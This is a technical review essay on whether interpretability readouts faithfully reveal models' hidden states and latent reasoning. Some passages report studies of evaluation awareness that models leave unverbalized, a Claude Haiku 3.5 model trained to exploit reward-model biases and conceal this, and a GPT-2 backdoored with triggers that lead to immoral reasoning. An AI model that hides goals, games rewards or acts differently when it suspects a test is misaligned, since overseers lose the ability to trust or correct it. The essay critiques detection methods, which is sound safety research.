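Sampling doesn't fully explain the omission, because even the readouts at tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. The activation at those tokens may not have held the suspicion, or the verbalizer may have left it out because it did little to help reconstruct the activation. The measure therefore missed awareness that the model had put in writing, so the absence of positive readouts in an evaluation is weak evidence that the model believed the scenario was real.

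### Does the translator recognise the test?

The rival explanation is that the activation contains the gist of the text, and the verbalizer labels that text as a test. This would produce much of the same evidence, because a coding benchmark looks more like a test than ordinary coding work does, and rewriting the question removes the features that make it look like one. The two coding transcripts that the measure marked as aware fit this explanation well, since their text was about evaluations.

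Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured evaluation awareness on real user traffic that had been flagged as harmful or as an attempt to get round the model's safeguards. Such traffic can look like an alignment evaluation, but measured awareness was low, so an alarming topic alone isn't enough to produce a positive. A verbalizer could still recognise other signs of an artificial scenario that real requests may lack.

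Steering seems like better evidence because the evaluation prompt stays the same, but it doesn't show that the unsteered model believed it was being tested. The researchers took the vector from a prompt about testing and added it at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the verbalizer may simply have reported the concept they added. The result shows that the readout responds to a "testing" direction in the activation, but the unsteered model may only have represented that the text was a benchmark question.

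The researchers speculate that a verbalizer is less able to draw its own conclusions than a model answering a follow-up question, because the verbalizer is given one activation rather than the whole transcript. But recognising a GPQA question doesn't take much inference, and one activation may be enough.

A useful control would give an ordinary copy of Opus 4.6 the text before each sampled token, ask it to describe what a model would be thinking, and apply the same grader to its descriptions. If these mentioned tests as often as the NLA readouts did, the readouts would provide no evidence beyond the text. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) made a similar comparison on a different task, predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of three activation-based tools, including NLAs, improved on predictions from the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually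 mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the NLA readouts explicitly stated that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time.

Another reason for caution is that a signal can pass the same group-level and steering tests as the NLA measure without being known to track awareness on any particular prompt. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained linear probes, a simpler kind of detector, on six open models. At the best layer, the probes separated evaluation prompts from real user prompts with an AUC above 0.7, and steering along the probe's direction made the four models they steered write more about being tested. But on individual prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and whether the model mentioned a test never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models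 a random direction did better. These correlations are hard to interpret because the models rarely mentioned tests, and a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

### Checks from outside the transcript

The NLA's own reconstructor can't settle whether a readout of an unstated belief is correct. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï used a reconstructor to test which of two descriptions better fitted an activation. It ranked the right description above one of a different activation in all 320 comparisons. When the two descriptions differed in a single false claim, it ranked the true version higher only 60.2% of the time, on 35 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Those claims were about the conversation, which is an easier case than an unstated belief. Replacing "suspects a test" with "takes the request at face value" might affect the reconstruction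 just as little.

Researchers can instead train a model so that its behaviour reveals the belief. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints (notes in code stating what kind of value a variable holds) more often in evaluations. After the researchers resampled the reasoning to remove every detected mention of evaluation, a gap in type-hint use of 7.0% remained in one model and 65.3% in another.

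*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* extends this idea to general prompts. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated, then trained it not to discuss evaluation in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to one set of exam questions, but in 0.1% when the researchers stated in the system prompt that this was not an evaluation, so it depends on more than the format of the question.

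The best activation-oracle readout had a median AUC of 0.632 across four benchmarks, with the sign as the label. The same model without its oracle training reached 0.580 when the researchers chose its best readout the same way, so the training added little. The best linear probe reached 0.661. The best result, 0.717, came from a variant of the logit lens that approximates the model's remaining layers with an averaged linear map. The study did not test NLAs. The sign is also a poor stand-in for the suspicion in the blackmail scenario, because it mostly followed exam-like cues and appeared in only 5.0% of answers to one set of harmful requests.

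Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs against facts from outside the text, with mixed results. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given NLA readouts than when given the text itself. The readouts therefore revealed information that the model couldn't report directly, although the verbalizer may have inferred some of it. In another test, they used the readouts to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and checked these judgments by removing the hint and running the question again. After the first 100 training steps, neither further training nor their improvements to the NLA raised the score. They suggest that the activation may hold little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

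A case from the Opus 4.6 audit gives better support for a readout about a belief. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one transcript where it replied in Russian, the readouts described the user as a native Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the readouts repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that the training data contained prompts translated into English with the replies left in the original language, and they later found such data. The verbalizer may have learned the same association from its own training, but the readouts predicted both the model's later behaviour and a feature of the training data that the researchers could check.

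### A planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model whose hidden motive they knew, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score responses during training. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal this.

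An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. To win, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known biases, and finding individual quirks was not enough. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA didn't help them find significantly more quirks, but it helped them connect the quirks to a common cause. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help.

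Although the correct answer is known in this test, it is unclear whether the NLA's words come from the audited model's activations or from the NLA's own knowledge. The researchers initialized the NLA from the audited model, as they would in a real audit. Its later training data didn't include the Oxford documents, but they acknowledge that its starting weights encoded implicit knowledge of them. A verbalizer that detects a recipe with unexpected chocolate could therefore produce the Oxford study from its own weights. Li and colleagues had found that a translator trained on invented facts sometimes attributed them to a target model that had never learned them.

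Readouts from NLAs for a later layer count against this explanation. They often mentioned specific biases but never reward models, and previous research had found features for reward-model bias at the earlier layer but not at the later one. If the verbalizer's memory were enough, the later-layer readouts should have mentioned reward models too, assuming that those NLAs also started from the audited model. This suggests that the activation contributes something to the readout. The audit therefore depended on choosing the right layer, which the researchers knew from the previous work.

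Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a more direct check. If the Oxford study still appeared in the output, it would have to come from the verbalizer. That could still be useful to an auditor, because the verbalizer's knowledge came from the audited model and would reveal what that model had learned. But it wouldn't show that the model was using that knowledge when it added the chocolate.

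The scores should also be read with some caution. The researchers changed an earlier grading rubric to credit evidence from a model's internals, which is the kind an NLA supplies. They then adjusted the rubric until it matched their own grades on 22 reports, and froze it before grading all the runs.

### Misaligned reasoning in continuous thoughts

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, planted misaligned reasoning in a latent-reasoning model. The data consist of 12,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral action and five written reasoning steps towards each type of conclusion. Ramjee trained GPT-2 with Coconut's method and added two trigger tokens to some prompts. Trigger T went with immoral reasoning, and trigger O allowed an immoral action only when T was also present:

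| Triggers | Reasoning steps in training | Action in training | Moral actions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| O | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| T | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| T and O | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

The case of interest is T alone, where the model is supposed to reason immorally and then act morally. Ramjee calls this state "armed", meaning that adding O would make the model act immorally. Because this definition is based on behaviour, researchers can label a state without interpreting the model's thoughts.

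The detector is a logistic regression that reads the 768 numbers of one continuous thought and outputs the probability that the model is armed. Ramjee trained a separate detector for each of six thoughts to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only O, then tested them on distinguishing prompts with T from prompts with no trigger. Accuracy fell steadily from 89.4% at the first thought to 58.3% at the sixth, where guessing would give 50%. An appendix implies 74.0% for the sixth thought, but accuracy declines in both sets of figures. Ramjee concludes that the model plans something immoral early on and then suppresses the plan.

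The experiment doesn't establish this, because T is present in one half of each comparison and absent from the other, in both training and testing. A detector that recognised only traces of T would score well on both. The signal could also decline because the trace of a prompt token fades as the model prepares an ordinary moral answer. The behavioural definition doesn't rule this out, because a model could act immorally whenever the prompt contains both triggers, without any immoral reasoning in its thoughts. A third trigger with no effect on reasoning or behaviour would help test this. If detectors could recognise it just as easily and its trace faded in the same way, there would be little reason to describe the signal as a plan.

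Even a perfect detector of this kind wouldn't explain the reasoning in words. In one situation, Jack borrowed $10,000 from a friend and never repaid it, and the immoral steps have him claim he gave the money to charity. The detector can report a 90% probability that the model is armed, but it can't show whether the thoughts contain the charity story, a different lie or no plan at all. It also can't invent a story, whereas a translator could invent one from the description of Jack's debt alone.

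## Translators trained on continuous thoughts

Ramjee could train a detector because the labels came from behaviour. A translator has to learn from sentences that explain continuous thoughts, and nobody has correct ones. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, point out that such thoughts have no human-readable "ground truth". *Latent reasoning oracles research notes*, on iter.ca, describes the problem as circular, because writing the training examples would require a working interpretation of the thoughts, which the translator was supposed to provide.

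Pan and colleagues could take their labels from an instruction in the target model's input, but an intermediate step such as 10 × 3 = 30 isn't in the input, and a latent-reasoning model never writes it down. Researchers therefore train on a substitute. Most use the gold trace, which has the right form but may not be what the model did. Some use the final answer, which is true of the model if they record the model's own answer, but contains no steps. Others use reconstruction, testing whether the original state or question can be rebuilt from the readout or the thought. This needs no labels, but it rewards any text or vector that preserves enough information, whether or not that information is about reasoning.

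### Learning from the gold trace

Zhao and colleagues train a single model both to reason in continuous thoughts and to translate them. Their method, SELR, adds two losses. The first is for the answer a, given the question q and the thoughts z, and the second is for the gold trace c, given only the thoughts:

L = −(1/|a|) log p(a | q, z) − (1/|c|) log p(c | z)

Here |a| and |c| are the numbers of tokens. For the second loss, the model receives its own thoughts with a prompt to write out the reasoning encoded in them. In one version, it writes the whole trace from all the thoughts. In another, it writes a single step from the matching thought, so there must be as many thoughts as gold steps. For text models, Zhao and colleagues train on single steps first and then on whole traces.

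An earlier system, Heima, uses separate decoders for different parts of the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues object that a separate explainer's account may not match the reasoning of the model it explains. Sharing weights, as SELR does, doesn't rule this out. SELR answers and explains in separate runs with different prompts, and only the answering run includes the question. It could get the answer mostly from the question and still write a good explanation from the thoughts.

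Other work also relies on written reasoning. *CoLT* (2026) describes a model in which each thought has to encode an equal share of the tokens in the written solution. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) measures how closely the latent vectors correspond to written reasoning.

Carmen's problem shows what can go wrong. Its gold steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Suppose the target model takes a shortcut: it detects that a crossword takes as long as two sudokus, treats the 3 crosswords as 6 sudokus, and computes (6 + 8) × 5 = 70 without ever computing 30 or 40. Suppose also that its thoughts contain the numbers 10, 5, 3 and 8, and the fact that the problem is about minutes per puzzle.

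In the training data, the gold traces for problems like this consist of two multiplications followed by an addition. The translator can learn to find the four numbers in the thoughts and write out that pattern. Its three steps will be correct even though none of them describes what the target model did.

The training loss can't detect this. The lowest average loss a translator can reach is the conditional entropy H(C | Z), which measures how uncertain the gold trace C remains once the thoughts Z are known. If the question Q can be recovered from the thoughts, then

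H(C | Z) ≤ H(C | Q)

and if every question has exactly one gold trace, the right-hand side is zero. A capable enough translator can then reach zero loss whatever calculation the target model performed.

SELR withholds the question from the translator, but the translator may still get the question's numbers from the thoughts. Zhao and colleagues write that withholding the question forces the thoughts to carry all the context needed for the solution, and that context includes the numbers. Because the second loss also trains the thoughts, the model can lower it by storing those numbers more clearly.

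A twin problem, a copy with one value changed, might not reveal the shortcut either. With 4 crosswords instead of 3, the target model would compute (8 + 8) × 5 = 80, and the translator would write 10 × 4 = 40, 5 × 8 = 40 and 40 + 40 = 80. The readout would change as it should. The shortcut is easier to detect when the target model gets the original problem wrong but the readout is still a correct trace ending in 70.

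### Reading addition steps from GPT-2

The small open-source project *Cocoracle* shows how hard it is to interpret even a modest success with gold traces. Its developer, syvb, used Coconut's method to train GPT-2 models to add multi-digit numbers, then trained activation oracles to recover the deleted steps. For 347 + 285, the first two steps are "7+5=12 write 2 carry 1" and "4+8+1=13 write 3 carry 1".

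The best oracle was a copy of the target model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. It received an activation from layer 18 at the position of one thought, added to its own state at double strength, and learned to write the gold step for that position. It got the step exactly right 6.9% of the time and had a token F1 (a measure of word overlap) of 34.2%. A separate oracle trained on the smallest GPT-2 never got a step exactly right but still had a token F1 of 26.4%, so much of the overlap may come from the steps' fixed wording. Every step contains "write" and many contain "carry".

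The exact matches are better evidence. syvb compares them with a random baseline of 0% and concludes that the oracle is reading a real signal. A fairer baseline is an oracle that ignores the activation and writes the same sum every time. There are 100 ordered pairs of digits, so if the digits are random, this oracle would get about 1% of first steps right. The real oracle's score of 6.9% is still well above that, so it probably gets some information from the activation.

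The oracle may only be getting the digits of the question. The two correct readouts that syvb quotes, "2+8=10 write 0 carry 1" and "4+4=8 write 8", both add two digits from the question, with no 1 carried over from the previous column. An oracle that can find the two digits can do the addition itself, and syvb chose to use a copy of the target model partly because it already understood arithmetic. Scores for steps with an incoming carry would be more informative, because the carried 1 comes from an earlier step and isn't one of the digits in that column.

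The target model got only 45% of the sums right when thoughts replaced all its steps, but syvb labeled each activation with the gold step that the thought had replaced. At least some of the labels for the other 55% probably describe a step that the model got wrong or never carried out.

syvb also trained linear probes on the smallest GPT-2. They identified which step the model was on, and the first token of that step, 100% of the time, and they predicted the complete answer 42% of the time. syvb takes this to mean that the information is present and that the difficulty lies in generating the text. But the first token of a step is a digit from the question, so predicting it doesn't show that the activation contains the result of the step.

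### An oracle that answered "72"

iter.ca's notes, whose code is in the same GitHub account, describe a different experiment on a Llama model with one billion parameters, trained with CODI to solve grade-school maths problems. They are one person's self-described "unpolished" notes, with no accuracy figures or control runs for the oracle, but they show clearly how the training tasks can shape a readout.

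The oracle read the continuous thoughts themselves and not activations from the middle layers. It trained on three tasks:

- predicting how removing a reasoning step would affect the final answer
- predicting the final answer early, from the thoughts
- working out the original question from the thoughts and the answer

The result was "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked "What is the model thinking about?", the oracle answered that the model was thinking "72", the final answer to the problem. The developer's explanation is that every training task involved the final answer, so the oracle became very good at predicting it but learned little about the steps before it.

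The thoughts may well have contained the answer, 72, so the readout could be correct about what was present in them. But it doesn't describe the reasoning, because the oracle was asked about the reasoning's content and gave its outcome instead. An evaluation that checked only whether readouts contained the right answer would have given this oracle a high score. The thoughts probably also contained more than the answer. When the developer scored ordinary tokens against them, much as the logit lens does, the numbers and operations from the gold trace were much more likely than incorrect ones.

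In the first task, a researcher can delete a thought, run the model and record what happens to the answer. This produces a label that is true of the model without anyone having to interpret the thought. But the label describes only the effect of removing the thought. For example, "Without this thought, the answer changes from 72 to 48" shows that the thought matters, but not whether it contained a product, a copied number or something else.

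The developer also suggests that latent reasoning could be harder to fake than written reasoning, because the model has no readable text to manage, though the developer still leans towards thinking that latent reasoning is worse for safety. Even if latent reasoning is harder to fake, the readout isn't necessarily trustworthy, since the oracle in these notes misdescribed the reasoning without any deception by the target model.

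### Rebuilding the question

The third task in the notes, recovering the question, is the whole training signal in Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?*. Their method, ReLAT, adjusts a model separately for each test question. The model first produces 16 latent thoughts. Each is a weighted average of the vocabulary's input vectors, with weights taken from the model's next-token probabilities. The same model then tries to write out the question Q from the thoughts E alone, and the loss adds up its errors:

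L = −Σₖ log p(qₖ | E, q₁, …, qₖ₋₁)

Sixteen updates adjust a small set of temporary weights to make the question easier to recover. The model then answers the question, and the weights return to their starting values.

Yuan and colleagues call a latent state faithful if it preserves the constraints in the question. This describes how the state relates to the input, so it differs from the faithfulness of a readout. They argue that being able to recover the question from the state is necessary but not sufficient for correct reasoning.

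The second half of that is clearly right, since a thought that copies the question would score perfectly without containing any reasoning. The first half is doubtful. After Carmen's first multiplication, a thought needs to contain only the 30 minutes already counted and the sudokus still to come, so it can drop the 10 and the 3. A thought that contains only the final 70 is even more useful for answering, but nobody could reconstruct the problem from it. The reconstruction score therefore favours states that keep their input, and it can fall as the reasoning progresses.

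ReLAT improves accuracy. With Qwen3-8B, it solved 22 of the 30 problems (73.3%) in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 17 (56.7%) for the best earlier method that passes latent states along unchecked. As a control, Yuan and colleagues used the same number of updates to train the model to predict the question's text directly, without going through the thoughts. On a set of hard science questions, the control scored 40.4% and ReLAT 48.0%, so reconstructing the question through the thoughts seems to matter.

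The published procedure uses the adjusted weights to generate the final answer from the original question, not from the thoughts the model practised on. The gain is evidence that the updates helped the model, but it gives little reason to think the thoughts contain readable reasoning.

The CODI oracle's developer proposes instead using reinforcement learning to train a model to find ordinary text that puts the target model in the same hidden state as a given thought. This resembles a natural language autoencoder, except that the target model itself turns the text back into a vector. Because the target model is fixed, it can't learn which states go with a verbalizer's habitual mistakes, as a trained reconstructor can. The text could still restate the problem or be nonsense that happens to produce the right vector. The notes include no test of the idea.

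### Starting with the decoder

All these translators have to learn the meaning of vectors that another process produced. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) instead build a code for written reasoning first, then train a model to think in it.

An encoder compresses a gold trace, such as "10\*3=30, 5\*8=40, 30+40=70", into eight vectors of 512 numbers each, and a decoder learns to turn them back into the trace. A second model learns to produce such vectors from the question. It starts from random noise ε and moves towards the trace's code z in small steps. In training, it sees points along the straight line between them,

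z(t) = (1 − t) · ε + t · z

where t runs from 0 to 1, and learns to predict the direction z − ε. For a new question it has no gold trace, so it follows its own predicted directions for 20 steps. The resulting vectors are its latent thought, and it then writes the answer from the question and the thought. The method, called FLaRe, has a second training stage in which the model proposes eight thoughts for each new question and learns from those that decode to the right final answer. This check doesn't cover the intermediate steps.

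The design largely avoids the labelling problem because each code is defined to represent a particular trace. It leaves open what happens when the model produces a vector that doesn't exactly match the code for any trace, and whether the model uses the thought in a way that matches the decoder's translation.

The decoder has two modes. One writes the symbolic trace from the thought alone. The other writes full sentences and also receives the question, because the thought doesn't contain the names and units. If a readout in the second mode mentions Carmen's crosswords, the word "crosswords" came from the question. Ouali and colleagues rightly use the symbolic mode for their tests.

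Even in that mode, the decoder can add content. During training, the researchers replaced 30% of the encoder's input tokens with random ones and added noise to half of the codes, but still required the clean trace as output, so the system learned to repair damage. The decoder is a three-billion-parameter language model, larger than the one-billion-parameter model whose thoughts it decodes. Ouali and colleagues suggest that the encoder may leave out details a strong decoder can recover. A code that stored only "10\*3" could still be decoded as "10\*3=30". The researchers acknowledge that decoding tolerates more error than the model's own use of a thought does, and that it can hide a mismatch between the thought and a clean code.

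A decoded trace counted as readable if it contained every intermediate result from the gold trace, in order, including the final one. This was true for 46.0% of GSM8K test questions after the first training stage and 48.6% after the second. For three other models, the decoded trace was the logit lens's top token for each thought. CODI scored 38.5%, Coconut 19.1%, and PCCoT, a method that refines a block of continuous thoughts in parallel, 7.8%. A model with six meaningless pause tokens in place of thoughts scored 3.8%, and random numbers matched at most 0.3% of the time.

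The gap between FLaRe and CODI is hard to interpret because the readers differ as well as the kinds of thought. Only FLaRe's reader could have filled in missing arithmetic, which would favor FLaRe. But the test was also stricter for FLaRe, which had to produce complete numbers, while a lens reading counted if the first token of the number matched.

The test also counts a correct trace as a failure if it uses different steps. After the second stage, 62.6% of decoded traces ended in the right answer, 14 percentage points higher than the share that contained all the gold results. Some of that difference may come from valid alternatives such as (6 + 8) × 5, and some from faulty steps that happened to reach the right answer.

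### Putting the twin's thought into the original problem

Ouali and colleagues used twin problems to test whether a readable trace has any effect on the answer. In their example, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question asks how old he will be in 3 years. The steps are 9 × 2 = 18 and 18 + 3 = 21. In the twin, Ann is 8, and the steps are 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 3 = 19. They ran the model on the twin, saved its thought, and put that thought into a run on the original question. The correct answer to the original question is still 21, but the inserted thought leads to 19.

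They did this for 824 pairs. The last column covers only those pairs where the model had answered both questions correctly without any intervention:

| Model | Gives twin's answer | Gives another answer | Keeps original answer | Gives twin's answer, both solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.2% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 48.4% | 19.8% | 68.4% |
| PCCoT | 27.7% | 51.6% | 20.8% | 62.3% |
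| Coconut | 7.3% | 63.2% | 29.5% | 19.2% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 39.7% | 51.6% | 8.7% | 91.4% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 37.3% | 47.7% | 15.0% | 76.1% |

FLaRe's figures in the first column are low mostly because it gets the twins wrong. In at least 96% of the cases where it gave neither answer, it also got the twin wrong when it solved the twin normally. The last column better indicates whether the answer depends on the thought, and FLaRe does well there.

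The second training stage raised accuracy on GSM8K from 55.3% to 59.1% but made the model rely less on its thoughts. When given the thought from a different question, the first-stage model answered only 5.9% of questions correctly, while the second-stage model answered 21.6%. With no thought at all, each answered about 40% correctly, so the model can answer many questions without the reasoning that the decoder displays.

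For the pairs where the changed number alters an intermediate result, Ouali and colleagues also read the inserted thought:

| Model | Gives twin's answer | Readout shows twin's values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 40.3% | 24.8% | 16.1% |
| PCCoT | 34.9% | 32.7% | 13.5% |
| Coconut | 8.9% | 44.7% | 6.4% |
| FLaRe, first stage | 44.1% | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 44.1% | 81.5% | 41.8% |

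When FLaRe gave the twin's answer, the readout showed the twin's values more than 90% of the time. For CODI and PCCoT, it did so about 40% of the time, so the readout often didn't show what had changed the answer.

An auditor, however, starts from the readout and needs to know how often the matching answer follows. When the first-stage model's readout showed the twin's values, the model gave the twin's answer only 50% of the time (40.5/81.0). When the readout didn't show them, the model gave that answer 19% of the time. For CODI the figures are 65% and 32%. FLaRe's readouts show the twin's values much more often, but a CODI readout that does show them is a better sign that the model will give the twin's answer.

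This probably makes FLaRe look less faithful than it is. Ouali and colleagues explain that the twin's thought often goes wrong after the intermediate value. If a thought decodes to 8 × 2 = 16 and then 16 + 3 = 20, and the model answers 20, the readout has described the calculation well, but it appears as a failure in the table. Comparing the model's answer with the last number in the decoded trace, correct or not, would measure agreement more directly.

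The twin's answer also can't show exactly what the thought contains. The model answers 19 if the thought contains the intermediate 16, but it could also answer 19 if the thought contains only Ann's new age and the model redoes the calculation from there, or if the thought contains only the 19. All three thoughts would pass the twin test, and in each case a decoder that can do arithmetic could write the same two steps.

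### Thoughts that the answer uses and thoughts that people can read

*CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats use and readability as separate requirements for latent reasoning. It studies systems that render the gold trace as an image of text, compress the image into a small set of vectors, and train a model to produce such vectors from the question. DeepSeek-OCR2, a model that reads text from images, then decodes the vectors without seeing the question.

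Their first requirement is that the answer must change when the latent thoughts are removed. The second is that the decoded text must be a valid derivation for the problem at hand. They tested an earlier system with continuous thoughts, RoT, and their own reproduction of one that picks its thoughts from a fixed set of codes, DLR-SFT. The table compares these with their new system, CALR. The first four columns give accuracy on 300 problems from GSM8K. The last two give the share of gold arithmetic steps that appeared in the decoded text, scored against the right problem and against a different one:

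| System | Normal | Another problem's thoughts | No thoughts | No question | Steps, right problem | Steps, other problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoT | 43.0% | 42.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1% | 1% |
| DLR-SFT | 53.0% | 53.0% | 51.0% | 1.0% | 53% | 13% |
| CALR | 64.3% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 61.9% | 74% | 7% |

The step scores are stricter than a search for matching numbers. A readout that mentions 28 gets no credit unless it also gives the right operands and operation, such as 4 + 24. Scoring the same text against another problem estimates how many matches would occur anyway, much like shuffling activations between problems.

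How well a model's thoughts decode into text can be a poor guide to how much its answer depends on them. DLR-SFT's thoughts decode into about half of the correct steps, far above the baseline, but deleting them barely affects the answer. RoT's performance collapses without its thoughts, even though they decode into nothing useful.

Wei and colleagues describe these as complementary failures, with RoT meeting the first requirement and DLR-SFT the second. But the first requirement is weak, and neither system would meet a stricter one that the answer change when the thoughts are replaced with those from another problem. RoT needs something in the slots where its thoughts go, but using thoughts from another problem leaves 98% of its answers unchanged. In both systems, the information specific to the problem reaches the answer through the question.

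Wei and colleagues trace the problem to training in which the model sees the question when it writes the answer. A model can then learn to answer from the question alone, while a separate loss makes the thoughts readable. CALR therefore adds a reader that receives only the thoughts z. In simplified form, the loss is

L = −log p(a | z) − η · log p(c | z) − λ · log p_OCR(c | z)

where a is the answer, c is the gold trace, and η and λ are weights. The first two terms come from the reader and the third from DeepSeek-OCR2. Both stay fixed while the model learns to produce thoughts that they can use. In the version shown in the table, the final model sees the question again when it answers, but its accuracy drops by only 2.4 points without it.

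CALR's 74% should be interpreted with some caution because DeepSeek-OCR2 both helped train the thoughts and measured how readable they were. The thoughts were trained so that this decoder could produce the gold trace from them, and the evaluation confirms that it often can. The thoughts could still contain both a readable trace and a separate copy of the answer, and the reader could be using only the copy.

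A further experiment makes this unlikely and separates the possibilities that the twin test leaves open. CALR produces its 32 thoughts in four blocks of eight, each depending on the blocks before it. Wei and colleagues took pairs of problems with the same final answer but different first results. Suppose the first result in Carmen's problem is 30 and the next step is 30 + 40 = 70, while the first result in the other problem is 20 and the next step is 20 + 50 = 70. They replaced the second block in Carmen's run with the one from the other problem and had the model regenerate the third and fourth blocks. If the model takes 20 from the new block and then continues with Carmen's problem, it should answer 20 + 40 = 60, which is not the answer to either problem. If it copies the final answer instead, it should answer 70.

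On two sets of 120 problems, the model gave the predicted answer 75.0% and 80.0% of the time. When the other problem had the same first result but a different final answer, the model kept its original correct answer in 87.5% and 82.5% of cases, the same rates as when the researchers put its own block back. The predicted answer therefore appeared almost as often as it could have. When they swapped the block only in the reader's input, without regenerating the later blocks, the predicted answer appeared 0.8% of the time. So the remaining arithmetic seems to happen as the model produces the later blocks, rather than in the reader.

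This is much better evidence that the reasoning model uses an intermediate value than a matching trace is. But it concerns the thoughts, not the sentences DeepSeek-OCR2 writes about them. Wei and colleagues took the intermediate values from the problems' solutions, so the experiment doesn't check whether the decoder would have reported 20 for the new block.

An earlier version of CALR shows that a readout can also get the order of events wrong. It learned to produce all 32 thoughts at once, with the same kinds of loss for answers and gold traces. Wei and colleagues then made it generate the thoughts in four blocks and erased or swapped the earlier blocks. Its accuracy stayed at about 51%, while the final version lost 25.1 points from erasing and 18.4 from swapping. A trace decoded from the earlier version could list 30, then 40, then 70, which would suggest that each step built on the last,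 even though the later thoughts made no measurable use of the earlier ones.

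## Lenses that disagree about the same state

The decoders for FLaRe and CALR could do some arithmetic themselves, so a correct step in their output may not have come from the thought. A lens is much less able to invent a step, but every lens is built on an assumption about the format of the state. Two lenses with different assumptions can list completely different words for the same vector.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, found this in Huginn, the recurrent-depth model that runs the same four layers repeatedly. They read each state s with two decoders. The logit lens normalises the state and multiplies it by the output matrix W. The coda lens first passes it through the coda C, the two layers that Huginn runs after its last round:

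logit lens: W · norm(s)

coda lens: W · norm(C(norm(s)))

They asked questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" and told the model to give only the answer. It ran 16 rounds, and they decoded the state at the last token after every layer. For one question, these were the top five tokens in the last round (some are only pieces of words):

| Layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
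| Second | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| Third | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| Fourth | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The pattern held across 100 questions. At the fourth layer, almost none of the logit lens's top tokens could begin a number, while nearly all of the coda lens's could. At the first two layers, the logit lens gave many numbers and the coda lens almost none.

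The coda is better suited than the logit lens to decoding the fourth layer. When Huginn runs normally, the coda receives the fourth layer's output, and because training used a random number of rounds, it has learned to handle that output at many depths. The output matrix never receives it directly. The nonsense from the logit lens therefore suggests a mismatch in format and doesn't show that the state is empty. Neither decoder was trained on the outputs of the first three layers, so it's hard to say which list to believe there.

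Nonsense is easy to discard, but the coda lens's words at the first layer are more likely to mislead. Someone who saw only "answer" and "clarification" might conclude that the model was deciding how to explain itself. The logit lens's digits may not mean much either. In the three examples that Lu and colleagues print for the first layer in round 8, the digits 3 and 5 appear every time and "TV" appears twice. The sample answers in the prompt were all numbers, so the digits may show only that the model is likely to write a number.

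The same lens can also give different results in different studies. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, applied the logit lens to Huginn as it answered eight chat prompts. The lens gave the token that Huginn wrote next a low probability throughout the rounds, at 2% to 4.5%, but within each round this probability peaked at the fourth layer, where Lu and colleagues had found nonsense. The two studies used different prompts and token positions, so a layer that the lens can't decode on arithmetic may be somewhat readable on ordinary prose.

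### Looking for the intermediate result

Lu and colleagues then looked for a calculation carried out step by step over the rounds. They kept 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. For 2 × 3 + 1, these are 6 and 7. If the model multiplies first and adds later, the 6 should move up the ranking in early rounds and the 7 should follow. To avoid the worst mismatches, they used the logit lens only at the third layer and the coda lens only at the fourth.

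With both lenses, the two digits rose together in the first few rounds, with the final result generally ahead. For most questions, the two swapped places around round 6, and Lu and colleagues suggest the model may have been re-evaluating its answer. They found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning but accept that it could be too subtle or too spread out for their tools to detect.

The baseline was the rank of the word "the", which is a weak comparison because any digit should overtake "the" once the model starts predicting a number. A digit that plays no part in the problem, such as 4, would be a better baseline. If the 4 rose as quickly as the 6, the 6's rise would not show that the model had multiplied anything.

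Huginn may also have done little latent reasoning for the lenses to detect. Without written steps, Huginn solved 3.1% of GSM8K problems after 4 rounds and 4.9% after 32, compared with 24.9% when it wrote its steps out.

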